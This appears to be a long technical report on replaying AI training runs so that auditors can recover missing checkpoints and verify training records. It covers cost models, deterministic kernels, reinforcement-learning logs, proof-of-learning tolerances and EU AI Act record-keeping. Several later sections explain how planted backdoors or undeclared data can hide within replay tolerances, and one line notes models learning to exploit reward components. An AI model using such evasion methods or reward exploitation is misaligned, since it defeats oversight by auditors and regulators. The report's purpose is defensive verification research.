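
Equal spacing is cheapest only if auditors are equally interested in every part of the run. If they are likely to ask mostly about certain periods, the best spacing within each period is proportional to

1/√q

where q is the number of requests per training step. Suppose that 90 of the 100 requests for the dense trillion-parameter model concern the last tenth of training. Leaving out the overhead, equal spacing would cost $24.5 million for storage and replay. Saving every 163 steps in the last tenth and every 1,470 steps before that would cost $14.7 million, or 40% less.

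Some periods also need more checkpoints for technical reasons. These include the first few hundred steps, which may be unstable, and any stretch affected by nondeterministic kernels or a faulty chip.

A developer who doesn't yet know which periods will matter can save more checkpoints than it intends to keep and delete some later. It can also add checkpoints by replaying part of the run while the original cluster is still running. Replaying 1,000 steps of the dense model would cost $500,000, and saving a state every 50 steps would add $240,000.

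### Running several replays at once

Even an affordable replay can take a long time. The trillion-parameter model's state alone would fill the memory of 125 H100s. On 128 of them, if they had enough memory for the calculations, one step would take 78 minutes, and replaying an average request with checkpoints 485 steps apart would take 13 days. The same request would take four hours on 10,000 GPUs. The computation costs about $120,000 either way, but using a different number of GPUs from the original run requires software that preserves the original order of the sums.

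The steps of a single replay have to run in order, but replays that start from different checkpoints can run in parallel. Xia and colleagues tested this on a small two-layer model with ten audit jobs, which included some checking besides the replay. One GPU took 1,040 seconds and four took 313. The speedup was 3.3 times rather than 4, partly because the jobs varied in length and some GPUs were idle at the end.

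With enough GPUs to replay every interval between checkpoints at the same time, a complete audit takes only as long as replaying the longest interval. Closer checkpoints therefore shorten the audit, although they don't reduce its total computation.

### Flor's hindsight logging

Engineers used parallel replay before auditors took an interest in it. *Hindsight Logging for Model Training* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents Flor, which lets engineers add a measurement after a run has finished. Recording everything in advance slows training, and repeating the whole run to get one missing measurement takes too long. Flor's approach comes from database recovery, which combines saved data with recomputation.

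Flor treats each pass through the training data, called an epoch, as a block whose result it can save. On replay, the program starts from the beginning, and Flor decides at each epoch whether to run the block or load its saved result:

- If the engineer wants something calculated between epochs, such as accuracy on test data, Flor loads every result and skips the training.
- If the engineer wants something from inside an epoch, such as the gradients, Flor has to rerun that epoch. It can give different epochs to different GPUs, each starting from its own checkpoint.

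The same method can work when a checkpoint is incomplete. Suppose Flor saved the model and optimizer after each epoch but not the learning-rate schedule, and an engineer wants to replay epoch 25. Flor loads the saved result of each epoch from 0 to 24 and runs only the short pieces of code between them, including the one that advances the schedule, so the schedule is in the right position by epoch 25. This would also help an auditor whose checkpoints lack a small part of the training state, provided the code can recompute it quickly.

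Flor adjusts how often it saves checkpoints to keep the slowdown in training within a limit the user sets, such as 7%. Garcia and colleagues report that replay was still orders of magnitude faster than retraining from scratch. The limit covers only the time spent saving, so a developer planning for audits would also have to budget for long-term storage.

### Storing a recipe in place of a model

MMlib can save a model without any of its weights. Strassenburg and colleagues designed it for cases such as electric cars, where a small model predicts the behavior of each battery and needs regular retraining as the battery ages. A central server rarely needs to recover a version, but it must be able to recover every one exactly.

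MMlib stores the first model in a series in full. For each later version, it saves a reference to the previous one, along with the training code, settings, data, and software and hardware details. To recover a version, it repeats the training. An accompanying tool runs a model twice and compares the results layer by layer. Most of the popular image models tested were reproducible, and the exceptions used outdated layers that had no deterministic version.

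The savings depended on the size of the training data. The researchers retrained five image models on sets of 512 pictures, which took up 72 or 94 MB. Saving the recipe for ResNet-152, whose weights take 242 MB, reduced storage by up to 70%. For MobileNetV2, whose weights take 14 MB, the recipe took several times as much space as the model. Nearly all of the recipe was training data, and MMlib can save a reference to that data instead if another system already stores it.

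Recovery became slower as the series grew, because each version depends on the one before it. In *MMlib*, a later summary, Strassenburg, Tolovski and Rabl recommend storing full copies when fast recovery matters most. Occasional full copies within a series would limit the delay, as checkpoints do in a training run.

Pretraining data takes little space compared with the weights it can regenerate. At four bytes per token, the 400 billion tokens that Open-1B used would take 1.6 TB, about the size of 100 of its full states. The trillion-parameter model's 20 trillion tokens would take 80 TB, the size of eight of its full states.

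## Replaying reinforcement learning

A pretraining replay can read every batch from disk because the text existed before the run began, but in reinforcement learning the model writes much of its own training data during the run. At each step, the model answers a set of prompts, a grader scores the answers, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. An answer, together with any actions the model took to produce it, is called a rollout.

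In reinforcement learning, the model writes text that it then trains on, so the batch x(i) in the formula S(i) = T(S(i−1), x(i)) depends on earlier weights. A last-bit difference in the weights leaves the next batch unchanged in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Everything the model writes after that token may also differ, and the replay then trains on different text from the original run.

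A seed and a list of prompts also leave out inputs from outside the model. Agents run commands, call web services and read pages that change, and the grader may be a person or another company's model. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), a paper on AI agents that test hypotheses, reports that on 19 September 2026 requests for DeepSeek-V4-Flash silently began going to a newer model. A run that had used the old model as its grader could no longer get the same scores from that service.

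### Repeating the updates or the whole run

Update replay stores every rollout, its reward and the batch it went into, and repeats only the weight updates. Full replay also regenerates the rollouts.

| What an auditor may want to check | Update replay | Full replay |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded rollouts and rewards lead to the recorded weights | Yes | Yes |
| The model at that step wrote the rollouts | No | Yes |
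| The grader gave the recorded rewards | Only by rerunning the grader | Only by rerunning the grader |
| A website or tool really returned the recorded response | No | No |

Update replay is enough for an auditor who only wants the missing weights, and it skips the compute-heavy step of generating text. It offers less protection against a dishonest developer, who could insert an answer the model never generated and assign it a high reward.

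The log for update replay can be small. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,000 steps with 4,096 rollouts each, or about 4.1 million in total. Suppose an average rollout has 4,000 tokens, and the log uses four bytes for each token and four for the probability the model gave it. The total is

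4,096,000 × 4,000 × 8 bytes ≈ 131 GB

Rewards and batch numbers add less than 1 GB. *QaRL* (2026) lists settings with the same number of rollouts per step and a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. If every answer reached that limit, storing 1,000 steps would take 537 GB.

If a full training state takes 10 bytes per parameter, the 131 GB log is as large as about eight states of the Qwen model, but only about 1% of one state of a trillion-parameter model. This is because the log grows with the amount of text, not the size of the model. Even if agents averaged 100,000 tokens per rollout, the log would take 3.3 TB, a third of one trillion-parameter state.

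Some developers already record much of this. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a service that logs each token as soon as the model generates it, so an interrupted answer can continue where it stopped. Restarting interrupted answers from the beginning would favor short ones, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. An auditor would need the developer to keep these logs after the run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends also recording the components of each reward, which can show which one the model learned to exploit.

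### Stored rollouts with inexact updates

Updates can differ even when the rollouts are identical. *Exact-Input Optimizer-Batch Replay*, from retrain's documentation, describes a tool that saves one batch just before the optimizer uses it, along with the state of the random number generator and hashes of the starting weights and settings. In a test on one GPU, the replay had the same inputs and loss as the original step, but the resulting weights differed by about 8% of the size of the update. The documentation attributes this to nondeterministic GPU calculations.

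Over many steps, such differences can ruin a replay. When Sheng and colleagues repeated the original updates on stored rollouts, the model's score on math problems rose at first, then fell almost to zero by step 100. A standard correction for differences between the original and replayed models delayed the failure until about step 600.

They explain the collapse with the quantity that the replay increases. For a prompt on which the original model is right with probability p, it is proportional to

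p · [−KL(π⁺‖π̂) + KL(π‖π̂)]

Here π is the original model at that step, π̂ is the replayed model, and π⁺ is the original model restricted to its correct answers. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term moves the replayed model toward the correct answers, and the second moves it away from the original model. The second term has no effect while the two models are identical, but once rounding makes them differ, it increases the difference. Sheng and colleagues expect deterministic updates to reproduce the run exactly.

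A different kind of training worked better. The model learned to imitate the stored answers, right or wrong, one batch at a time in the original order. On average, its scores on four benchmarks stayed within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original run's. This recovers the original model's performance but not its weights. Training repeatedly on only the last of the 1,000 batches also came within one point of the final scores on three benchmarks, so matching scores are little evidence of how the original run reached them.

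### Batch-invariant kernels

Full replay has to reproduce the generated text as well. Developers usually generate rollouts with an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and update the weights with a separate training engine. The inference engine writes one token at a time, while the training engine processes the whole text at once. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the same kernel may therefore receive inputs of different shapes and add numbers in a different order. The two engines then assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. The inference engine's own probabilities can also vary with batch size, as described earlier.

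A batch-invariant kernel gives a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines this formally. If request x is at position i in batch B and at position j in batch B′, then kernel K is batch-invariant if

K(B)ᵢ = K(B′)ⱼ

bit for bit, for all such batches. The definition assumes the same hardware and software throughout. In a matrix multiplication, the kernel can meet it by calculating each row separately, with the additions in a fixed order, however many rows there are.

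The program that schedules requests must avoid splitting texts in ways that change the order of the sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example with two texts of 6,000 tokens each, an attention kernel that works in blocks of 2,048, and a scheduler that processes up to 8,192 tokens at once. The scheduler would normally take all of the first text and 2,192 tokens of the second, cutting the second text 144 tokens into its second block. If the first text had a different length, the cut would fall elsewhere and change the order of the sums. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048.

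The random choice of each token also has to repeat. SGLang adds a random number, computed from the request's seed, to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The same scores and seed always give the same token.

Fixed orders also slow generation. LMSYS measured slowdowns of mostly 25% to 45%. The average was 34% for the two faster attention libraries, compared with 61.5% for the original version from Thinking Machines Lab. *CoRun* (2026) reduces the restrictions by padding batches to a fixed size. Most kernels then only have to give the same result at every position in the batch, so they can keep their faster, size-specific settings.

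### Tree-Based Invariant Kernels

Batch invariance doesn't guarantee identical results when the number of GPUs sharing each matrix multiplication changes. This matters in reinforcement learning because the inference engine often splits matrices among several GPUs while the training engine doesn't. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, which solve this with a fixed pairwise sum like the one described earlier.

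The researchers tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter Mistral, Llama and Qwen models on math problems in twelve configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with batches of 8, 16 or 32. They also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in nine of these configurations. With ordinary kernels, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave twelve different outputs to each question in one problem set, one per configuration. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average number of different outputs per question to 7.9, and the tree-based kernels reduced it to one for every model.

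On four GPUs, the complete method increased the Qwen model's response time by 22% to 63%. Batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of this and the tree-based sums for another 5 to 30. When memory ran short, vLLM's scheduler divided long prompts in ways the user couldn't control, so the researchers processed one request at a time in one of the 32-billion-parameter setups.

vLLM on four GPUs and a training engine that did not split the matrices gave identical probabilities for every token when both used matching kernels. The probabilities stayed identical in a small reinforcement learning run with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This run compared the two engines and did not test whether repeating the training would give the same result.

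Such agreement could reduce the computation needed for full replay. The training engine can calculate the scores for all the tokens in a recorded answer in one pass instead of generating the tokens one by one. The auditor could then add the seeded random numbers to the scores and check that each recorded token had the highest total.

### Deterministic modes in open libraries

Several open libraries now offer repeatable reinforcement learning. In slime, which uses SGLang for generation and Megatron for training, the user turns on both programs' deterministic modes, switches to FlashAttention-2, and otherwise applies nearly the same settings as the vLLM guide described earlier. That guide includes a script for a model with half a billion parameters.

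*Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (Hu, Huang and colleagues) describes a deterministic mode for the library verl. The user has to enable it separately for generation, the model in training, the reference model and any reward model that grades the answers. The reward model then handles one request at a time, which slows it severely. If PyTorch has no deterministic version of an operation, verl only prints a warning, whereas slime's settings stop the run. An auditor would need to check verl's output for these warnings.

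vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* takes another approach and uses the same forward calculations in vLLM and TorchTitan, a training engine.

| Software | Test | Slowdown | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| slime with SGLang | Two runs of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave identical curves | Mostly 25% to 45% for generation | At release, no mixture-of-experts models and no splitting across more than two GPUs |
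| verl | Script for five steps with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter reward model | 10% to 30% without a reward model | Works only with vLLM and single-turn answers |
| vLLM with TorchTitan | Engines matched exactly over 100 steps of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model | 2.4 times slower | One machine, with generation and training taking turns |

SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documentation now includes an example with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but the example covers generation, not a repeated training run.

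Rollouts with several rounds of tool use may be bitwise reproducible. Hu and colleagues say they can't be, because tools take varying amounts of time and requests reach vLLM in a different order. But with batch-invariant kernels, the order of arrival shouldn't affect the text. Timing can still affect verl's seed, which depends on which copy of the inference engine handles a request. A seed tied to the rollout and the round would remove this dependence, although the tools would still have to return the same responses.

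### Logs for asynchronous training

Large runs often generate and train at the same time, so that neither set of GPUs has to wait. The trainer may then train on answers generated with older weights. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a system that pauses generation in the middle of an answer, loads the new weights and continues from the text so far.

Suppose the model writes the first 1,200 tokens of an answer with version 410 of the weights and the rest with version 411. If the trainer is on version 412 when it uses the answer, the early tokens are two versions old and the later ones are one version old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures this lag for each token. According to *Laminar* (2025), the lag in its system depends only on how long the answer takes and how fast the trainer updates the weights. A seed determines neither of these, so the developer has to log what happened during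 the run.

*Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, shows what such a log can contain. The system labels each rollout with the version that generated it and the training step that may use it, and stores the probability of each token. It discards rollouts that are more than one step old. The update uses the ratio

ρ = current probability / recorded probability

to correct for the change in weights. If a token had a probability of 0.02 when the model wrote it and has 0.03 now, ρ is 1.5. The stored probability lets an auditor repeat the update without the old weights. The log also has to show which rollouts went into each batch and in what order, because that depended on when they arrived.

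For full replay, the log must record the token at which each weight change happened, because a single version label isn't enough if the weights changed partway through an answer. The *Motif 3* system keeps the attention values it has already computed when new weights arrive, so a replay that recalculated them with the new weights could produce different text.

Checkpoints also have to include finished rollouts waiting for the trainer. Full replay requires the unfinished rollouts as well, with their stored attention values. Some of those values may have been computed with weights older than the checkpoint, so the auditor couldn't recompute them from it.

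### Tools and changing environments

Update replay needs only the text that a tool returned, but full replay has to give the model the same response at the same point. If an agent edits files and starts programs, its conversation isn't enough to rebuild its environment. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves an agent's files and running processes together with its conversation after completed actions. The method is meant for recovering from failures during training, and the paper tests it on models with up to 32 billion parameters. It excludes remote services that the agent can change, since restoring the agent's own machine doesn't undo changes made elsewhere.

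Developers can also replace live tools with recorded responses. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) builds a training environment from more than 100,000 responses to 40 functions. The same call always gets the same response, and a call that isn't in the collection gets an error. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) also reuses recorded responses, but if one is missing, it runs the live tool. To replay such a run, a developer would have to save those live responses as well.

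*DeepSeek-V4* makes the strongest claim, that its sandbox platform's log can faithfully reproduce any past session. The log records every command and result in order. The paper reports no test of this claim, and reproducing a session would not reproduce the weight updates that followed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says that demand later grew to millions of sandboxes running at once, so a full replay would have to coordinate a very large number of sessions.

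No published work appears to have replayed a long agentic training run with live tools and compared the resulting weights. The largest model in the repeated training runs described here had 8 billion parameters. Update replay would be the easier method to test first, because the stored rollouts already include the tools' responses, so nobody has to run the tools again.

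## What approximately reproduced weights can show

A replay can diverge from the original run in many ways during reinforcement learning, but it can also diverge during pretraining. The developer may have lost a driver version, sold the GPUs or used a kernel with atomic additions. An auditor who wanted the model from step 41,250 then gets weights that are probably close to the originals but don't match their hash.

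The hash doesn't show how close the replayed weights are to the originals. To estimate this, the auditor can continue the replay to step 42,000, where a checkpoint is stored, and measure the distance between the replayed weights and that checkpoint. Whether that distance is small enough depends on what the auditor wants to know and whether the developer had a reason to deceive.

### Proof-of-learning

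The best-known early method assumed that every replay would miss slightly. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted developers to be able to prove that they had done the work of training a model, for instance after someone stole it. The developer saves the weights every k steps and records the settings, the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples. A verifier then checks the record as follows:

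1. The starting weights must look like random draws from the declared distribution, or come with a proof of their own.
2. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each saved copy and the next.
3. In each pass through the data, the verifier replays the intervals with the largest movements, where errors in a false record should be easiest to see.
4. The record passes if every replay ends within a set distance of the saved weights.

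The tolerance is the largest distance between the replayed and original weights that still counts as a match. It has to be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than the distance between two independent runs, which use the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batch orders.

Jia and colleagues measured both distances for ResNet-20, the small image classifier mentioned earlier:

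| Replay | Error, as a share of the distance between independent runs |
|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.1% |
| The whole run of 78,000 steps | 95.5% |
| The whole run, with deterministic settings | 56.9% |

Replaying the whole run with the original starting weights and batches produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Saving the weights every 390 steps, which is one pass through the data, gave a smaller error than the deterministic settings did. Those settings also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They didn't reduce the error for a larger classifier, ResNet-50, probably because most of its randomness came from operations that the settings didn't control.

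Jia and colleagues proved that the number of possible training paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, and concluded that a long run could not be reproduced exactly. The proof assumes that the hardware and its libraries add independent noise at every step. Developers have since removed that noise on fixed systems, so the conclusion no longer holds there. Where the noise is still present, the proof remains a good reason to keep the intervals between checkpoints short.

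### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* adapted the method for regulators, who may want to know what data a model learned from. The paper calls this proof-of-training-data. It divides the replay's error by the distance the weights moved during the interval:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

W₀ is the stored checkpoint at the start of the interval, W is the stored checkpoint at the end, and Ŵ is the final weights from the replay. If the original run and the replay each moved the weights by 10 units and finished 1 unit apart, the error is 1/10, or 0.1.

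Suppose the weights move 10 units during an interval, a replay of that interval ends 1 unit from the original weights, and independent runs of the same model finish 130 units apart. Proof-of-learning would divide the replay's error by the distance between independent runs, giving 1/130, or about 0.008. Dividing by the movement gives 0.1, which is more informative for a single interval. A tolerance of 100 units would be below the distance between independent runs, but ten times as large as the movement in the interval.

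The researchers tested the measure on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. In one interval they added undeclared data, either 50% more web text or 5% more text from computer code. They then replayed the interval with only the declared data. In both cases the result differed from the stored checkpoint by more than the results of honest replays did, so a tolerance just above the honest errors would have detected the added data.

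The paper also introduces a test that needs no replay. Models tend to do slightly better on text they have just seen than on similar text they have never seen. For a piece of text d, the test calculates

M = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.20 at both ends of an interval, while the loss on a declared training text falls from 3.20 to 3.12. M, the average held-out loss minus the loss on the text, then rises from 0 to 0.08, which suggests that the model trained on that text during the interval. In the experiments, M was highest on average at the checkpoint immediately after the interval in which the model trained on the text. Running the new tests on 1% of the data would take about 1.3% of the computation used for training.

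This method helps an auditor whose replay did not match the original run, because it uses the original checkpoints directly. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. An auditor can't use the method to look for undeclared data, because the calculation requires the text of that data.

### Snapshots from the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed linking training records to the chips that ran the training. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a hash of that copy. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips. For every hash they found, the developer would have to produce the matching weights and a record of the training that led to them.

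The original weights would have to match the hash exactly, but weights reproduced by replaying the training record would only have to be close to the originals, because Shavit expected hardware noise to prevent a perfect match. Inspectors could use the record to check compliance with rules on computing power, data, the share of steps spent on reinforcement learning, or benchmark scores.

Shavit estimated that about 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100.

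Some later systems, including those of Donaghy and colleagues and Xia and colleagues, require exact matches, while that of Jin and colleagues still allows small differences in ordinary checks. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, comparing weights at every step, as in proof-of-learning, would take more than 140 times as much storage as the paper's exact replay method and still leave some chance of error.

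### Setting the tolerance

Jia and colleagues say the verifier should set the tolerance before checking begins, and that the right value depends on the hardware, model, data, interval length and training settings. As a rough guide, they suggest the average size of a few weight updates. They also suggest that a law could prescribe acceptable values. But a single number would be hard to justify, because the same model can have very different reproduction errors at different stages of training.

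An auditor could instead measure the error on intervals known to be honest and set the tolerance at the largest value. This produces more false alarms than one might expect. If the auditor measures n honest intervals and then checks m comparable ones, which are also honest, the chance that at least one exceeds the tolerance is

m/(n + m)

because the largest of the n + m errors is equally likely to come from any of them. With 20 measurements and 10 checks, the chance is one in three. Reducing it to 5% would take 190 measurements. The auditor could raise the tolerance instead, but then larger changes would also pass. It is probably better to treat a failure as a reason to repeat the interval more carefully, preferably on hardware closer to the original, before accusing anyone.

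The measurements also have to include the differences between the auditor's system and the developer's. On a deterministic system, 20 replays of the same interval give identical weights, but all 20 may differ from the original by the same amount. To learn how large that difference could be, the auditor has to vary whatever is uncertain, such as the GPU model, the parallelism layout or the library version.

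### Averages over many test items

A close copy of the weights is good enough for many purposes. Each interval's replay starts from a stored checkpoint, so errors don't carry over from one interval to the next, and the replayed weights can be checked against the stored checkpoint at the interval's end. If the two are close at step 42,000, the replay was probably at least as close to the original run at step 41,250, because differences usually build up during training, though two runs can also drift apart and come back together.

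Many audit questions also concern averages. Suppose the original model answered half of 500 test items correctly. The items are only a sample of the questions the auditor could have asked, and the standard error of the score is

√(0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. A different set of 500 items could easily have given 48% or 52%, even with the exact original weights.

Now suppose that 20 items change between right and wrong when the replayed model replaces the original, and that each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The gains and losses largely cancel, so the score typically changes by about 4.5 items (√20), or 0.9 percentage points. That is well within the sampling error, so the replay estimates the model's general ability nearly as well as the original weights would.

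If the auditor wants the original's score on exactly those 500 items, sampling error doesn't apply, and the 0.9 points are the whole uncertainty. Using more items would reduce both errors, but it wouldn't correct for a replay that was consistently better or worse than the original.

### Small differences with large effects

Weight distance treats every direction of change alike, but a model's behavior doesn't. For a small change, the effect on one output is roughly

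Σ sᵢΔᵢ

where Δᵢ is the change in weight i and sᵢ is how sensitive the output is to that weight. If the changes are random, most of their effects cancel. If they all push the output the same way, the effects add up. In a model with a billion weights, the most effective change is about 30,000 times as powerful as a typical random change of the same length.

Rounding differences change the weights roughly at random, at least at first, whereas each training example pushes them in a direction that makes a particular output more likely. A few hidden examples can therefore change what a model does in one situation while moving the weights very little. Donaghy and colleagues make this argument against both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data, citing 2025 work on backdoors by Souly and colleagues.

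*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* acknowledges that its method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations. False records have passed published tolerance tests, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verification that withstands deliberate attack as an open problem.

Tolerances can hide accidents as well, as they did with at least half of the production faults in ByteDance's debugging tests.

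### Whether these are the original weights

Close weights can show that two models are related, but they can't prove that the auditor has recovered the original model. Independent runs end with weights far apart even if they use the same data, so a much smaller distance suggests that both models came from the same run, or that one is a lightly modified copy of the other.

Approximately reproduced weights can settle some disputes. In the earlier example, the run went back to step 41,000 after a loss spike, so it produced two models at step 41,250, one from before the rollback and one from after. If an auditor finds an unlabeled file of weights, replaying both branches can show which one it came from, as long as the two models differ by more than the replay error. To show that the file matches the original model exactly, the auditor needs a hash of that model recorded during the run.

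### How well the model scored at a step

A close copy is usually good enough to estimate a benchmark score, but the stored checkpoints may already give the answer. If the model scored 49% at step 41,000 and 50% at step 42,000, it probably scored about the same at step 41,250, so a replay would add little. Replay is more useful when the score changed a lot between stored checkpoints.

Suppose a rule applies once a model scores above 50% on a test of hacking skills, and the score rose from 30% to 70% over the interval. If it rose steadily, it increased by 0.04 percentage points per step. A replay whose score may be off by 2 percentage points can locate the crossing only to within about 50 steps in either direction. That would be precise enough to tell whether the model passed 50% before a particular day, but not which batch raised the score above 50%.

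Several replays show how much the noise matters. The auditor could report that five of them scored between 49.0% and 50.6%, instead of giving a single figure. The original score may still lie outside that range. If the original run had the same kind of noise as the replays, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it is either the highest or the lowest is

2/(n + 1)

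ignoring ties. With five replays this is one in three. Nineteen replays reduce it to 10%, and 39 reduce it to 5%.

For the dense trillion-parameter model in the cost calculations, 19 average replays would cost about $2.3 million, enough to store around 190 more full checkpoints for five years. Repeated replays therefore make more sense for recovering checkpoints that weren't saved than as a planned alternative to saving them.

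Checking the replay against scores that the developer logged during the original run takes fewer resources. Most training programs record the loss at every step, and some developers also run benchmarks regularly. If the replay follows the logged losses closely and reproduces a benchmark score from step 41,200, its score at step 41,250 is more credible. The auditor has to use the same test setup as the developer.

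### Whether the model had a rare or triggered behavior

A rare behavior is hard to measure even with the original weights. If a model does something harmful in one of 1,000 conversations, 500 test conversations have only a 39% chance of showing it. It takes about 3,000 to raise the chance to 95%. With a replayed model, the auditor also has to consider that the replay may have changed the rate.

A backdoor that only a secret phrase activates is even harder to detect, because ordinary tests may never include the phrase. If the developer planted it with undeclared examples during the interval, a replay with the declared data would leave it out, and the auditor could end up testing a clean model whose weights were very close to those of the compromised one. Finding a behavior in a replay is good evidence that the declared training could produce it, but failing to find it is only weak evidence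 that the original model lacks it.

The stored checkpoints are more useful here because they contain the original run's weights. Suppose the behavior is absent at step 41,000 and present at step 42,000. If ten replays with the declared data all fail to produce it, the records probably omit something that mattered, even if every replay ended within the tolerance. The cause may still be innocent. If some of the replays produce the behavior, chance may explain the difference.

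This comparison works only if the auditor already knows which phrase to look for. Otherwise, the auditor needs an exact replay to rule out undeclared data.

### What the model would have answered

The repeated-run experiments showed that models with similar overall scores can still give different answers, so approximately reproduced weights are poor evidence of exactly how the original model would answer a single prompt.

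A short answer from the original model may still be safe to infer from a replay. Suppose the model always picks the most probable token. If that token has a probability of 60% and the next has 10%, replays that change these figures by less than a percentage point will all pick the same token. If the probabilities are 30.1% and 29.9%, the replays may disagree. Long answers have many places where this can happen. If each token had a 0.2% chance of changing, a 300-token answer would have a 45% chance of differing somewhere.

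An auditor investigating a complaint should look for a log of the answer itself. The auditor can then run several replayed models over the logged text and compute the probability each assigns to every token. If the probabilities are high under all the models, the log is plausible. If they are close to zero under all of them, the auditor should examine the log and the replay more closely. Without a log, the auditor can estimate how often a model like the original would have given a harmful answer, but can't determine which answer a particular user received.

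### What the model contained internally

Some researchers examine a network's internal features, which are patterns of activity that track something in the input, such as whether a text contains computer code. A feature that was already present at step 41,000 will probably survive a short replay in much the same form, because the original run and the replay both continue from the same weights at that step. A feature that formed during the replayed interval may involve different neurons in each run. Earlier experiments found different internal representations even in networks that had reached the same low-loss region.

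A close copy may be enough to support the claim that the model had developed a feature for computer code by step 41,250. The auditor can strengthen this claim by looking for the feature in the stored checkpoints on either side and in several replays, then switching it off in each to see whether the effect on the model's answers is the same. A close copy is weak evidence that a particular neuron was responsible for the feature, so a claim about one neuron requires the original weights.

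### Honest gaps and reasons to deceive

Suppose a developer submits an interval with a tolerance of 0.1, and the replay has an error of 0.05. The developer lost track of a driver version and has nothing to gain from the result. The auditor can replay the interval with each of the two or three drivers in use at the time. If those replays differ by about 0.05, the missing record explains the error, and the regenerated weights are good enough for estimating benchmark scores.

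The second developer is suspected of training on forbidden data. A driver difference could explain the same error, but so could a deliberate change that stayed within the tolerance. Additional honest replays would give a better estimate of the noise. They wouldn't show how much harm a change of that size could do, and nobody has established a general limit on that harm.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assumes that a developer will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Such a developer could use a tolerance for differences between the original and replayed weights to hide cheating, and could cite lost records as an excuse for needing that tolerance. The auditor can remove much of this excuse by requiring deterministic kernels and regular hash commitments before training starts, and by asking for the replay on the original type of GPU.

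*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* suggests another step for cases where only the developer has suitable hardware. The auditor picks an interval, and the developer retrains it on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often. The auditor then picks one of the shorter intervals, and they repeat the process until the interval is short enough for the auditor to replay. Less noise builds up in an honest run over a shorter interval, so the auditor can also lower the tolerance each time. But if the developer's cluster can't exactly reproduce the stored checkpoint at the end of the interval, the new checkpoints belong to a second run, which the auditor can link only approximately to the first.

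## The records that rules require and developers keep

An auditor can do none of this unless the developer has kept the checkpoints, training data and other records that a replay needs. AI laws mostly require developers to describe and test their models, which produces different records.

### European rules

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to regulators on request. The documentation must cover the training and testing process, evaluation results, and the items listed in Annex XI. These include the training methods, the main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power used. The list doesn't include checkpoints, data order, random seeds or training code. A provider could describe its data thoroughly without recording which batch was used at a given training step.

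Article 53 also sets no period for keeping the documentation. The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), a voluntary code of practice for these models, commits its signatories to updating the documentation and keeping earlier versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. This commitment covers descriptions of the model, so a signatory could delete every intermediate checkpoint and still comply. A separate measure covers models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The extra documentation for them concerns evaluations, adversarial testing and system architecture.

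Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify, a developer has to release the model under a license that lets people modify and share it, and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't depend on whether anyone could reproduce the training.

The Commission's powers to ask for material are much broader than the duties to keep it. Under Article 91, it may request the documentation or any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, to evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, from July 2026, lists what the Commission may ask for:

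- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it;
- any level of access that the provider's own employees have.

This might be enough to run a replay inside the company if the company still had the records. The list includes the machines that host the model but not the cluster that trained it, though the clause on employees' access might cover the cluster too. Neither the regulation nor the two articles mention checkpoints, data order or seeds, or require a provider to preserve such material in case the Commission asks for it.

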